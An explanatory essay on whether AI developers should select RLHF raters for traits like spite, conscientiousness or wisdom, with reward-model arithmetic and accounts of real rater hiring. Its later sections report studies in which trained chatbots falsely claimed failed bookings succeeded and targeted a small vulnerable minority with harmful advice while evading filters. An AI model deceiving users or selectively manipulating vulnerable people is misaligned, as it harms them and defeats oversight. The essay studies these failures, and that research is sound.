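# Criteria for choosing measurable traits to select human raters for AI feedback

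## How do human raters shape an AI model, and how are they chosen?

Human raters judge an AI model's outputs so that its developer can train or test it. Developers also call them annotators or labellers, and most are contractors. In the most common form of the job, a rater reads two chatbot answers to the same request and marks the better one. In another, the rater grades a single answer against a list of requirements. The developer then trains the model to give answers like the ones raters preferred, so the choice of raters can affect how the model behaves.

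A developer can choose raters for their skills, nationality or opinions. It can also choose them for a rater trait, which is a fairly stable personal characteristic such as honesty, spitefulness or care in reasoning. Trait selection means admitting, rejecting or weighting raters by their score on a measure of such a trait. Whether this is worth doing depends on how the trait affects the risk from AI, whether people with differing views want raters to have it, and whether anyone can measure it. It also depends on how developers use ratings and how they already choose raters.

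### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. It then tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including abuse and falsehoods. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides into four steps. First, people rank the model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, another model learns from the rankings to score any output. Fourth, further training pushes the language model towards outputs with high scores.

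Suppose raters compare two answers to a user's question about how US presidential elections work. In answer A, the model admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. Answer B describes the Electoral College fluently but says there are 270 electors, when there are 538. A rater who knows the subject or looks it up may well rate A higher, while one who judges by polish will choose B.

The developer collects tens of thousands of such choices and trains a reward model on them. A reward model takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical tool for paired comparisons:

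P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the predicted probability that a rater will choose answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher than B, P is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, P is 88%. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

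Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. Suppose it scores A at 0 and B at 1, and the rater picks A. Then P is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Training pushes A's score up and B's down in proportion to 1 − P, so choices with a low P move the scores most. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so one person's judgment on one request carries a lot of weight.

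The formula has no term for who the rater was. If 60% of the pool prefers A, the best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41, whether the other 40% are careless, malicious or right. Changing the pool changes this number if the new raters prefer A at a different rate.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the earlier version of the model, but its weight of 0.02 restrained the model only lightly. If training ran all the way to the optimum of score minus penalty, a lead of 0.41 in A's score over B's would multiply the model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp(0.41/0.02), which is several hundred million. Real training stops far short of this, and OpenAI mixed in other objectives, but a modest majority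 among raters can still become a nearly uniform pattern in the model's answers.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured how faithfully the scores track people's preferences. On helpfulness data, their reward models' probabilities matched raters' choices very closely. They added that the scores predict what users will like only if the raters represent those users well. They also split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. Past about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models began to disagree, and the one used in training gave higher scores because the language model was exploiting its quirks.

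The election question comes from the same work. Anthropic researchers wrote both answers as a test, and the reward models scored the false one much higher. The test was a little unfair because the reward models had been trained only on model-written text. But Bai and colleagues had not expected their raters to check facts, and the raters often preferred answers with broken web links.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

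OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, and they gave candidates four tests:

- Candidates flagged sensitive passages, and the researchers measured agreement with their own flags.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers again measured agreement with themselves.
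- Candidates wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
- Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked because it could not legally hire by demographic group.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the third, and the team described its final choice as subjective. Two of the tests measured how closely candidates' judgments matched those of OpenAI's researchers, one measured tactful writing, and one relied on candidates' self-reports. None measured a trait such as honesty.

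The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, from the same suppliers but with no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate. However, the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, a gap wide enough for almost anyone to see. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether screening matters in close cases, where a spiteful or careless rater would disagree with the rest.

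A further experiment found that who the raters were had a small effect. The team split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

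Anthropic's approach was looser. Bai and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who held the site's "master" qualification, and later added people from Upwork. They spot-checked workers' writing instead of filtering by agreement, because they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with the model also judge its answers well. They checked only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data, and kept a select list. They largely let these workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, although they told them that "lying isn't helpful". Afterwards they found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

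In a pool of only twenty people, one unusual rater could supply several per cent of what the reward model learned, and a check on prose style would not have caught a rater who wrote well but had bad intentions.

### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

Since then the work has moved towards experts. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks for testing models, drew on 38 people from eight countries, each with a doctorate, an MBA or equivalent experience. A vendor recruited and managed them. They wrote 15 to 60 grading criteria for each task, and reviewers marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. In describing recruitment, *ProfBench* also mentions attention to detail and performance under ambiguity, which are closer to traits than anything in OpenAI's four tests.

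*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on language models from Poland, describes rater selection more fully. The research institute NASK set applicants practical tasks, such as correcting flawed outputs and writing better ones. Successful applicants then went through a calibration phase, and only those whose labels agreed with experts' labels above a threshold moved on to live work. NASK also assigned raters by the sensitivity of the work, keeping controversial and toxic material for its own affiliated staff, who had extra training in ethics and safety.

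Most large developers buy ratings through intermediaries, and what is known about how those firms hire comes largely from journalists and workers. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), follows a writer called Katya through hiring and two projects at Mercor, a company that sells training data. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV. The job offer required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. In her first project, she wrote model answers and criteria for judging them, and nobody told her whose model they were for. In her second, which began with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed, she rated real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and how well it followed instructions. She doesn't mention a personality test.

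That leaves open what Mercor's interviewer scores and what other firms do. A vendor can screen applicants for personality without telling the applicants or the customer's readers. Mercor claims to have more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, and 凤凰网 reports that about 30,000 work in a given week. Many of the five million may have done little more than sign up, but a firm that uses under 1% of its list in a given week could be selective about character if a customer asked.

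Pay and personal circumstances affect who becomes a rater before any test is given. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For law, medicine and finance, the hourly rates open to US residents ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at another. People who accept $24 an hour for legal work probably differ from those who accept $300, though nobody designed the difference in pay as a filter.

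### What AI feedback has replaced

Human comparisons are slow and expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with data delivered over about six weeks and much of the early batches unusable. Many teams new to RLHF therefore skip human data and use AI feedback. Another model reads the two answers and picks one, usually by applying a set of written principles, such as a constitution, which is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. The AI's pick can enter the Bradley–Terry formula exactly as a person's would.

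In its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, Anthropic changed how it described its training during 2026. February's card for Claude Opus 4.6 named both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the company's techniques. June's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 named neither, and described the aim of training as a model whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. Human raters still had a role. According to the same card, crowd workers help improve the models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behaviour), and Anthropic repeated the statement in July for Claude Opus 5.

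AI feedback has taken over part of the comparing, and a constitution now states the target that human choices alone once defined. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. There is still demand for human work. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that in late 2026 Mercor was planning an office in Asia to win customers there, including Chinese model developers. Specialists also still make plain comparisons. Business Insider's *inside the unseen operation to turbocharge claude code* describes software engineers, hired through the data company Snorkel, choosing between pieces of code from two unnamed models.

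People also have a broader influence when they write the standards used to judge many answers. An AI rater can apply a constitution written by people to any number of answers. Developers can't test an advertisement or a financial analysis by running it, as they can a program, so they pay professionals to write criteria for good work. Developers can then use these criteria to grade outputs the professionals never see, so a careless or dishonest criterion does more damage than a careless choice between two answers.

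Human ratings are also the standard for checking AI raters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores for open-ended answers with 25 human ratings of each answer. The raters came from Prolific, an online panel, and were prescreened on a list of criteria. On many answers the 25 raters disagreed widely, so a model's measured agreement with humans depends on which humans rate the answers. Tests of models' behaviour also depend on who the raters are. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, ten per scenario, to establish which of two actions people prefer, and compared models with the result. The paper breaks down its raters by nationality, age and gender.

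How much safety testing relies on people varies by model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a trial of how much the model helped people with expert-level biology. It also asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and none thought so. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations increasingly rely on its models, since Claude had helped debug the software that tested it. For Opus 5, Anthropic limited chemical and biological testing to automated assessments, reasoning that an earlier model was already more capable in that area.

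### What developers do not disclose

In each of these three cards, the passage on crowd workers covers fair pay and safe workplaces but does not name the platforms or give the number of workers, the tests they passed or how often they agree. Such limited disclosure is not unusual. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that grades developers on openness, gave Anthropic the mark for data acquisition based on a general statement that mentions "data-labeling services and paid contractors". A leak revealed the name of one supplier, Surge AI. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a document listing the sites Surge workers could use when writing prompts and answers for Claude, and more than 50 they had to avoid.

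Academic researchers publish more, but still little that would help someone studying rater traits. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to audit 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. Researchers frequently reported how they recruited raters and what expertise the raters had, but often left out training, pay, language proficiency, social background and agreement rates, especially in studies that evaluate models. Coyne finds that even when developers describe how they select raters, they often give only some of their reasons, or none, and often don't say whose judgment the raters' choices are meant to represent.

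## What makes a rater trait worth selecting for?

Trait selection would add a test of character to the tests of skill that developers already give. Applicants might fill in a questionnaire or make choices in a simulated task. The developer would first have to decide which traits deserve a test. Three criteria help with that:

- **Relevance to risk:** differences in the trait change ratings in ways that could make an AI system more or less dangerous.
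- **Uncontroversial desirability:** people with differing moral, political and religious views agree that raters should have the trait.
- **Measurability:** someone can measure the trait reliably and validly in the people applying, at an acceptable cost.

The criteria come from several discussions, none of which lists all three together. *What is malevolence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest. It is mainly about people who might gain control of very powerful AI, but it ends with a list of research questions that includes whether malevolent RLHF raters are a concern and how common they are. Other questions on the list are which malevolent traits pose the gravest risks, whether anyone can devise measures that people can't game, and whether using such measures in hiring would be socially acceptable. That last question is about accepting a test, which is slightly different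 from agreeing that a trait is good.

Others have asked related questions. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments on the people whose judgments are meant to guide AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) asks how to identify people who will "safeguard the future wisely", and how to screen workers in high-security laboratories for traits that make accidents more likely. Prolific's customers can already set criteria for raters' traits as well as their language and background, according to *Measuring Human Judgment for AI Safety*, a summary by the investment researcher Sacra of an interview with a Prolific executive.

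A developer could also filter the ratings instead of the raters. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests removing human feedback that could favour spite. But a single choice rarely reveals a motive. A rater who prefers the crueller of two jokes may be spiteful, or may just find it funnier. A pattern across hundreds of choices would reveal more, but looking for one means assessing the rater.

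### Relevance to risk

A trait matters only if it changes ratings and the changed ratings affect the model's safety. A developer can test whether a trait changes ratings by showing the same pairs of answers to raters who score high and low on it. Some pairs should include a dangerous option, such as an answer that hides a failure from the user. To test the effect on safety, the developer can train one model on each group's choices and compare how often the two models deceive people or give dangerous help. Extraverted raters, for instance, might prefer chattier answers and so produce a model that is chattier but no more dangerous.

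Developers can't test for every pleasant trait, because too few applicants would pass. If half the applicants pass each of five unrelated tests, only about 3% pass all five.

Most people would want a rater to be conscientious, meaning diligent, orderly and dutiful, and psychologists have measured this trait for decades. A conscientious rater would look up the number of presidential electors and reject an answer of 270, which makes the model more accurate. But it is unclear whether selecting for conscientiousness makes severe harm less likely, such as a model deceiving its developer or helping someone build a weapon. A conscientious rater would also follow bad instructions carefully. Careless raters let convincing falsehoods through, and training then rewards them, so selecting for conscientiousness could plausibly help prevent a catastrophe, but this is still a guess.

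### Uncontroversial desirability

A developer could test for agreement by describing what a rater with the trait would do and asking people from different parties, religions and countries whether raters should have more of it. The trait passes if a large majority in every group wants more and hardly anyone wants less. Checking each group separately matters because 80% approval overall could hide almost unanimous opposition in a minority group.

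One reason for the criterion is that a few staff choose the raters, while people with all kinds of views use the model. Coyne gives a more precise account by distinguishing three roles that raters can play.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. The designers should therefore pick people who are likely to judge as they would, as OpenAI did when it tested applicants' agreement with its researchers. A trait is then worth selecting for only if it predicts agreement with the designers.

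Under the evidence model, designers use raters to learn something they don't know, such as whether an answer is true. They should choose raters for their knowledge and judgment, and may exclude people who lack either. Trait selection fits this model most naturally, because honesty and care make anyone's testimony more credible. But if the designers only want to learn what the community thinks, they are running a poll, and respondents need no special qualification.

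Under the authority model, raters resemble a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer even when there is no correct answer. Their authority depends on their being a random or representative sample of the public, so any filtering by character weakens it. A filter that everyone endorses presumably weakens it least.

Party affiliation, though strictly a group membership and not a trait, fails this criterion badly. One question is enough to measure it, and it could be relevant to risk if one party's supporters were more willing to approve of, say, AI-assisted surveillance. But a developer that hired only those supporters, or only their opponents, would give a large part of the public good reason to distrust its model, and a rival could hire only from the other side.

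The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to decide which humans provide input. According to the paper, input from a broader group should make the system fairer, and a principled approach should also make feedback more accurate. Breadth would be an argument against selecting raters by trait if it improved accuracy by itself, but adding raters helps only when their mistakes tend to cancel out. For example, a thousand raters who all judge answers by how polished they are won't correct one another's mistakes about the Electoral College.

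Coyne's main recommendation is to split rating into separate dimensions and design a process for each. A developer could use a panel selected for honesty and care to judge factual accuracy, and a representative panel to judge how the model should handle abortion or immigration.

Selecting for a trait that everyone wants in raters can still produce an unrepresentative pool. Careful people, for example, may differ from careless ones in age, education or politics. A developer can at least compare the pool before and after selection, then recruit or reweight to correct any imbalance.

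### Measurability

A measure must give consistent scores, and there must be evidence that those scores reflect the trait. Both must hold among job applicants, who have a reason to make themselves look good, so a questionnaire that works on anonymous volunteers may fail on them.

*What is malevolence?* says that higher stakes justify more invasive and more expensive assessments. For raters, the stakes depend on how much influence each one has. A day of interviews would be hard to justify for one rater among thousands, who has far less influence than the head of an AI company. It might make sense for a specialist whose written criteria will be used to grade a model's answers across a whole field.

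Wisdom is the clearest example of a trait that is hard to measure. Few people would object to wise raters, and wisdom seems relevant whenever an answer has consequences that a hurried reader would miss. But the Global Priorities Institute treats how to measure wisdom as an open problem. It asks whether there could be better measures of truth-seeking, intellectual honesty and similar attitudes, perhaps based on observed behaviour, and whether they could stay accurate when people have an incentive to score well. It also asks whether past conduct, or reports from people who know the person, could be used instead.

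A developer that selected raters for wisdom anyway might buy a test labelled "wisdom" that measures fluency, or agreement with the person who wrote the test. It would reject wise people who write awkwardly. Worse, it might relax its other checks because it believed that wise people had trained its model.

### Why one criterion can't make up for another

Suppose a developer hires the applicants with the highest scores. If the relationships involved are roughly linear, a simple formula gives the benefit:

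G = b × r × i

G is the fall in the share of dangerous answers that raters choose. b is the effect of the trait, measured as how far that share falls when the trait rises by one standard deviation, a common unit for how much people differ. r is the correlation between test scores and the actual trait. i is how many standard deviations the hired applicants' average score is above the average for all applicants. Hiring the top half gives an i of about 0.8.

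If b is 4 percentage points for a trait and r is 0.5 for its test, hiring the top half reduces dangerous choices by 1.6 points. A test half as good would achieve the same for a trait that mattered twice as much, so a weak result on one criterion can be tolerable. But b and r are multiplied, so if the test is worthless or the trait has no effect on dangerous choices, selection achieves nothing, however well the trait does on the other criterion.

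The formula doesn't include whether people agree that a trait is desirable, because selection on a contested trait can work perfectly well. That effectiveness is objectionable because, when people disagree about which direction is better, a stronger effect and a more accurate test only help whoever controls hiring push the model further towards one side. Selectors should therefore test for a trait only if people agree that it is desirable, however accurate the test is.

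### Variation, stability and work samples

A trait can meet all three criteria and still not be worth testing for, for example if applicants hardly differ in it. Nearly everyone with a doctorate can read a long answer attentively, so a test of that ability would separate very few of them. Earlier stages of hiring may already have narrowed the range, so figures from the general public don't show how much variation is left. *What is malevolence?* lists the distribution of malevolent traits among RLHF raters as an open question.

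The trait also has to be stable, because a developer tests an applicant once and may then use that person's ratings for months. Research on opinions gives some cause for concern. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research in which people routinely gave answers without holding real opinions, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the context, and describes the problem as pervasive in judgments about values. Traits may be steadier than opinions, but if the same rater would choose differently a week later, a steady trait can explain only part of the choice. Testing a sample of raters twice, some weeks apart, would show how stable their scores are.

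The trade magazine SHP Online (2023) argues that in dangerous workplaces, context influences people's judgment of risk more than personality does, that psychometric risk profiles do not yet look reliable, and that labelling workers would distract from their circumstances. This is weak evidence about raters because it comes from an opinion piece about a different kind of work, but it suggests comparing personality tests with changes to the rating task. If clearer instructions or another two minutes per answer improve ratings more than a personality test does, the developer should pay for those first.

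Finally, the test has to reveal something that a sample of the applicant's work does not. Work samples are cheap and hard to dispute. Bai and colleagues relied on them partly because the quality of a conversation was easy to assess by intuition, and they banned a few people whose data was very poor. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) recommends using a small number of well-chosen raters who each do a lot of work or, if that is too expensive, giving applicants a language test. It also suggests regularly comparing raters' work with expert ratings, discarding the data of anyone who strays too far, and using response times to help identify people who haven't read the text.

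Work samples and check items already detect much of what a conscientiousness test is meant to detect, and they measure the behaviour directly. A trait measure is more useful where the behaviour is rare or easy to hide. For example, a spiteful applicant can write an excellent sample and match the experts on every check item, then choose differently from them on the few requests where someone could get hurt.

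### Selecting the best or excluding the worst

Developers can use the same score to hire the people at the top of the scale or to turn away those at the bottom. Harris's *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (the risks of human extinction and of suffering on a vast scale) also considers using scores as information, without a fixed cutoff.

Whether to hire the highest scorers or only exclude the lowest depends on how the trait affects ratings. If ratings improve steadily as the trait increases, the developer should hire from the top. Hiring the top half raises the average score by about 0.8 standard deviations, while rejecting the lowest 5% raises it by only about 0.1. If a few extreme people cause nearly all the harm, excluding them prevents most of it, and the average score hardly matters. *What is malevolence?* puts the prevalence of psychopathy, a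 lack of empathy and guilt combined with antisocial behaviour, at about 2% or more of the general population. If raters resemble that population, a pool of 40, the size of OpenAI's in 2022, has about a 55% chance of including at least one person with psychopathy.

Exclusion produces many false alarms because the people it targets are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It rejects 16 dangerous people and 49 harmless ones. This lowers the proportion of dangerous people in the pool from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 230, but three quarters of the people rejected are harmless. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, since these traits lie on a continuum and applicants just above and just below the line barely differ. A developer could hire borderline applicants and keep them away from sensitive material, much as NASK in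 Poland reserved work with such material for its own staff.

It is easier to agree on which raters to exclude than on which to select. People who disagree about how forgiving or cautious a good rater should be can readily agree to turn away someone who enjoys cruelty. Exclusion also keeps most of the pool, which matters to anyone who wants raters to represent the public. And it avoids assuming that more of a good trait is always better. The most cautious 10% of applicants, for example, might train a model to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a recipe that involves a knife.

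## How could a rater's traits change the risk from an AI system?

A rater's traits can cause harm only indirectly. A spiteful rater, for example, may prefer the crueller of two answers. That rating changes the reward model, which changes how the language model behaves, and that behaviour can hurt someone.

Suppose a user writes that a former business partner cheated him and asks what to do. Answer A explains how to recover the money. Answer B does the same and adds a plan for wrecking the partner's marriage. A vengeful rater may choose B, but that choice may not teach the language model to recommend revenge. Other raters may outvote this one on similar requests. The reward model may learn to favor another feature of B, such as its length. The language model may never write anything like B during training, so there would be nothing to reinforce. If it does learn to recommend revenge, the harm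 depends on what people use it for. A chatbot that suggests petty revenge does limited damage in each conversation, while an agent that negotiates for a company could do far more.

So a trait's effect can fade at any link. It can also grow, because training amplifies modest majorities among raters.

Some raters reward bad conduct because they like it, and others because they don't notice it. These two problems need different tests and remedies.

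### Raters who like bad conduct

Psychologists use the term "dark traits" for traits marked by disregard for other people's welfare. Besides psychopathy, the best known are narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating people for one's own ends) and sadism (pleasure in others' suffering). Two closely related traits are spitefulness (a readiness to harm others at a cost to oneself) and vengefulness (a readiness to harm others in return for a perceived wrong). People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the rest, so some researchers treat them all as expressions of a single "dark factor".

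Sadism, narcissism and Machiavellianism would probably affect ratings differently. A sadist might enjoy a cruel answer about a stranger. A narcissist has less reason to enjoy it, but might reward a model that flatters him. A Machiavellian who is paid by the hour may not care what the model does, and may click whatever gets the work accepted.

Mild versions of malevolent traits are common. *What is malevolence?* reports on a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. In a separate long-running survey, about 12% said in 2021 that they take revenge for a serious wrong. The share of raters who would reward cruelty may be lower, because the first two questions prompt people to think of someone they hate,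 and a rater reading a stranger's conversation usually has no such person in mind. Estimates of psychopathy also depend heavily on the test. A meta-analysis of 16 samples put it at 4.5% of adults across all instruments, but at 1.2% with a checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour.

The fear of dark traits comes mostly from political history. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and argues that leaders like them make war, reckless decisions and permanent tyranny more likely. It calls the evidence for several of these links fairly weak. Most of this doesn't apply to raters, who don't have a leader's power, but the essay also warns that AI systems could inherit malevolent people's values or habits, including being more willing to carry out threats and less willing to compromise.

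Of the traits that could change the risk from an AI system, Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has analyzed spite in the most detail. It calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the agent wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This definition covers general hostility, vengefulness and hatred of a particular group. A spiteful AI might cause suffering because it values suffering. It might also get into destructive conflicts that another AI would avoid, because it counts the other side's losses as gains.

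A small example shows the effect on conflict. Two AI systems dispute resources worth 100 and can either split them evenly or fight. If they fight, the first has a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 20 whatever the outcome. The first system can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, and the second 40 − 20 = 20. A system that cares only about its own share accepts the 50. Now suppose the first system subtracts s times the other's share from its own. The split is then worth 50 − 50s to it, and fighting is worth 40 − 20s. If s is greater than one third, it prefers to fight, even though both sides can expect less from fighting than from the split.

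Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways in which training could produce spite:

- It could work as a commitment, because opponents give way to a system that they expect to fight at any cost.
- It could be a direct path to a high score when training rewards systems for beating one another.
- A system could infer it, rightly or wrongly, from human preferences or demonstrations.
- It could arise by accident, when a system generalises badly from something else it learned.

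Raters matter mainly for the third. If a model learns from someone who often retaliates with nothing to gain, a spiteful goal explains the data well. But a rater could also reward ruthless bargaining without any ill will, because negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. A test for spite would not screen out a rater who makes this mistake.

Center on Long-Term Risk also observes that a general wish to harm others, even at great personal sacrifice, is rare in humans, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is very common, and that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Developers can therefore screen out the few sadistic raters, but not everyone who enjoys seeing wrongdoers punished. Telling raters how to treat retaliation, or filtering their feedback, would probably work better against ordinary vengefulness. Developers can't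 simply tell raters to reward leniency, because the group wants AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. It says that developers still lack good tests for telling justified punishment from spite.

Less spiteful AIs may also be easier to exploit. In the example, a system with s = 0 accepts any offer above 40, since that is what it expects from fighting, while a system with s = 1/3 rejects anything below 50. A rival who knows this will offer the first system 41. Center on Long-Term Risk expects the effect to be small, because the rival may know little about the system's preferences or may have committed itself to a bargaining policy beforehand. And if the system is pursuing goals that people don't share, people have less reason to mind when a rival exploits it. Overall the group, which proposes reducing spite, thinks that doing so is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

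### Raters who miss bad conduct

Most raters who reward a false or manipulative answer probably mean no harm. A credulous rater believes a confident claim, a careless one doesn't read to the end, and one susceptible to flattery gives extra credit to an answer that praises the question.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can lead a chatbot to exploit such gaps. They trained a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to mark the chatbot down for admitting it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was claiming that the booking had gone through, carrying on as if nothing had happened, or talking the user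 out of the trip.

The researchers then had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies about successful bookings stopped, but the chatbot got better at talking people out of travelling, which the filter didn't catch.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about learning from human feedback, describes how training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so that accidental errors can develop into skilled deception. A rater's carelessness is therefore worse than random noise. Random mistakes average out over enough data, but if a certain kind of answer reliably leads a rater to make a mistake, the model can learn to produce that kind of answer. Williams and colleagues point to a user study from the same period in which RLHF taught models to convince real people that wrong answers to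 factual and coding questions were right.

Better working conditions can help raters notice much of the bad conduct they would otherwise miss. If the log of the failed booking is visible, even a fairly careless rater will give the lie a lower rating. The log makes no difference to a rater who enjoys watching users get cheated. Check items also catch careless raters more readily than malicious ones, so character tests are more useful for finding raters who like bad conduct than raters who miss it, although the second group is probably far larger.

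### When a few bad raters matter

Suppose that 95% of raters choose a spiteful answer over a decent one 20% of the time, and the other 5% choose it 90% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this rate into a gap between the spiteful answer's score and the decent one's. Here is how the gap changes with the share of spiteful raters:

| Share of raters who are spiteful | Spiteful answer chosen | Reward gap |
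|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 5% | 23.5% | −1.18 |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |

If 5% of the raters are spiteful, the gap moves from −1.39 to −1.18, and training still pushes the model firmly towards decency. Spiteful raters have to make up about 43% of the pool before the gap changes sign. This is the best argument for not worrying about a few bad raters, and it seems right for ordinary requests that many people judge.

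A small group of raters can change the majority preference when the other raters are nearly split. If the others choose the harsher of two answers 48% of the time, the remaining 5% of raters bring the pooled rate to 50.1%. But an answer that nearly half of ordinary people prefer is unlikely to be very dangerous by itself.

The argument also depends on having other raters who can outvote a spiteful one. When a spiteful rater is the only judge of a comparison, the spiteful answer wins 90% of the time. With two ordinary raters added and a majority vote, it wins 33% of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of similar comparisons will average out a single bad label anyway, but a written grading criterion or an item in a small safety test may have no similar items to offset a mistake.

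Rare topics have the same weakness on a larger scale. If 200 of 100,000 comparisons concern hostage negotiation, and one spiteful specialist judges half of those 200, that person supplies 0.1% of all the data. But the pooled rate on hostage negotiation is 55%, as in the table's last row, so the model learns to prefer the spiteful answer on that topic. Developers give specialists this sort of influence because few other people can do the work.

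Finally, the averaging fails if the model can distinguish ordinary raters from spiteful ones. The gap is then −1.39 with ordinary raters and +2.20 with spiteful ones, instead of −1.18 overall, so the model gets the highest reward by behaving well with the first group and badly with the second.

Williams and colleagues produced this result in a simulated therapy setting. They made a small minority of users easy to influence, so they approved of replies encouraging a harmful habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation included background on the user. When only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harm in their conversations, but behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This happened even when the background didn't describe these users as gullible, because any consistent difference was enough for the model to tell them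 apart.

The team's shorter post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, adds that harm to the vulnerable users barely depended on their share of the population. It suggests that the absolute number of exploitable ratings matters more than the percentage. Similarly, a model doesn't need 5% of its training text to be about Paris to talk about Paris. If the absolute number does matter more, a developer that doubles its data while keeping the share of bad raters at 2% makes this problem worse.

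The usual safeguards did poorly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The original model and the one that targeted 2% of users did not differ on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Filtering out harmful conversations also failed in the therapy setting, even though the filter caught most of them. The researchers think that slightly worse replies, mild enough to pass the filter, earned higher ratings than good ones, and that the model extrapolated from these to still worse ones. A rater who always prefers the slightly nastier of two acceptable answers could have a similar effect, and nobody reading the answers one by one would see a problem.

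Williams and colleagues simulated all the users because of the cost and ethical problems of testing real ones. Their main experiments used a small model, Llama-3-8B, but related tests on Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also produced harmful behaviour. They say paid raters are harder to target because a model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. However, raters who chat with the model before judging it, as Anthropic's did in 2022, can reveal information about themselves in their messages.

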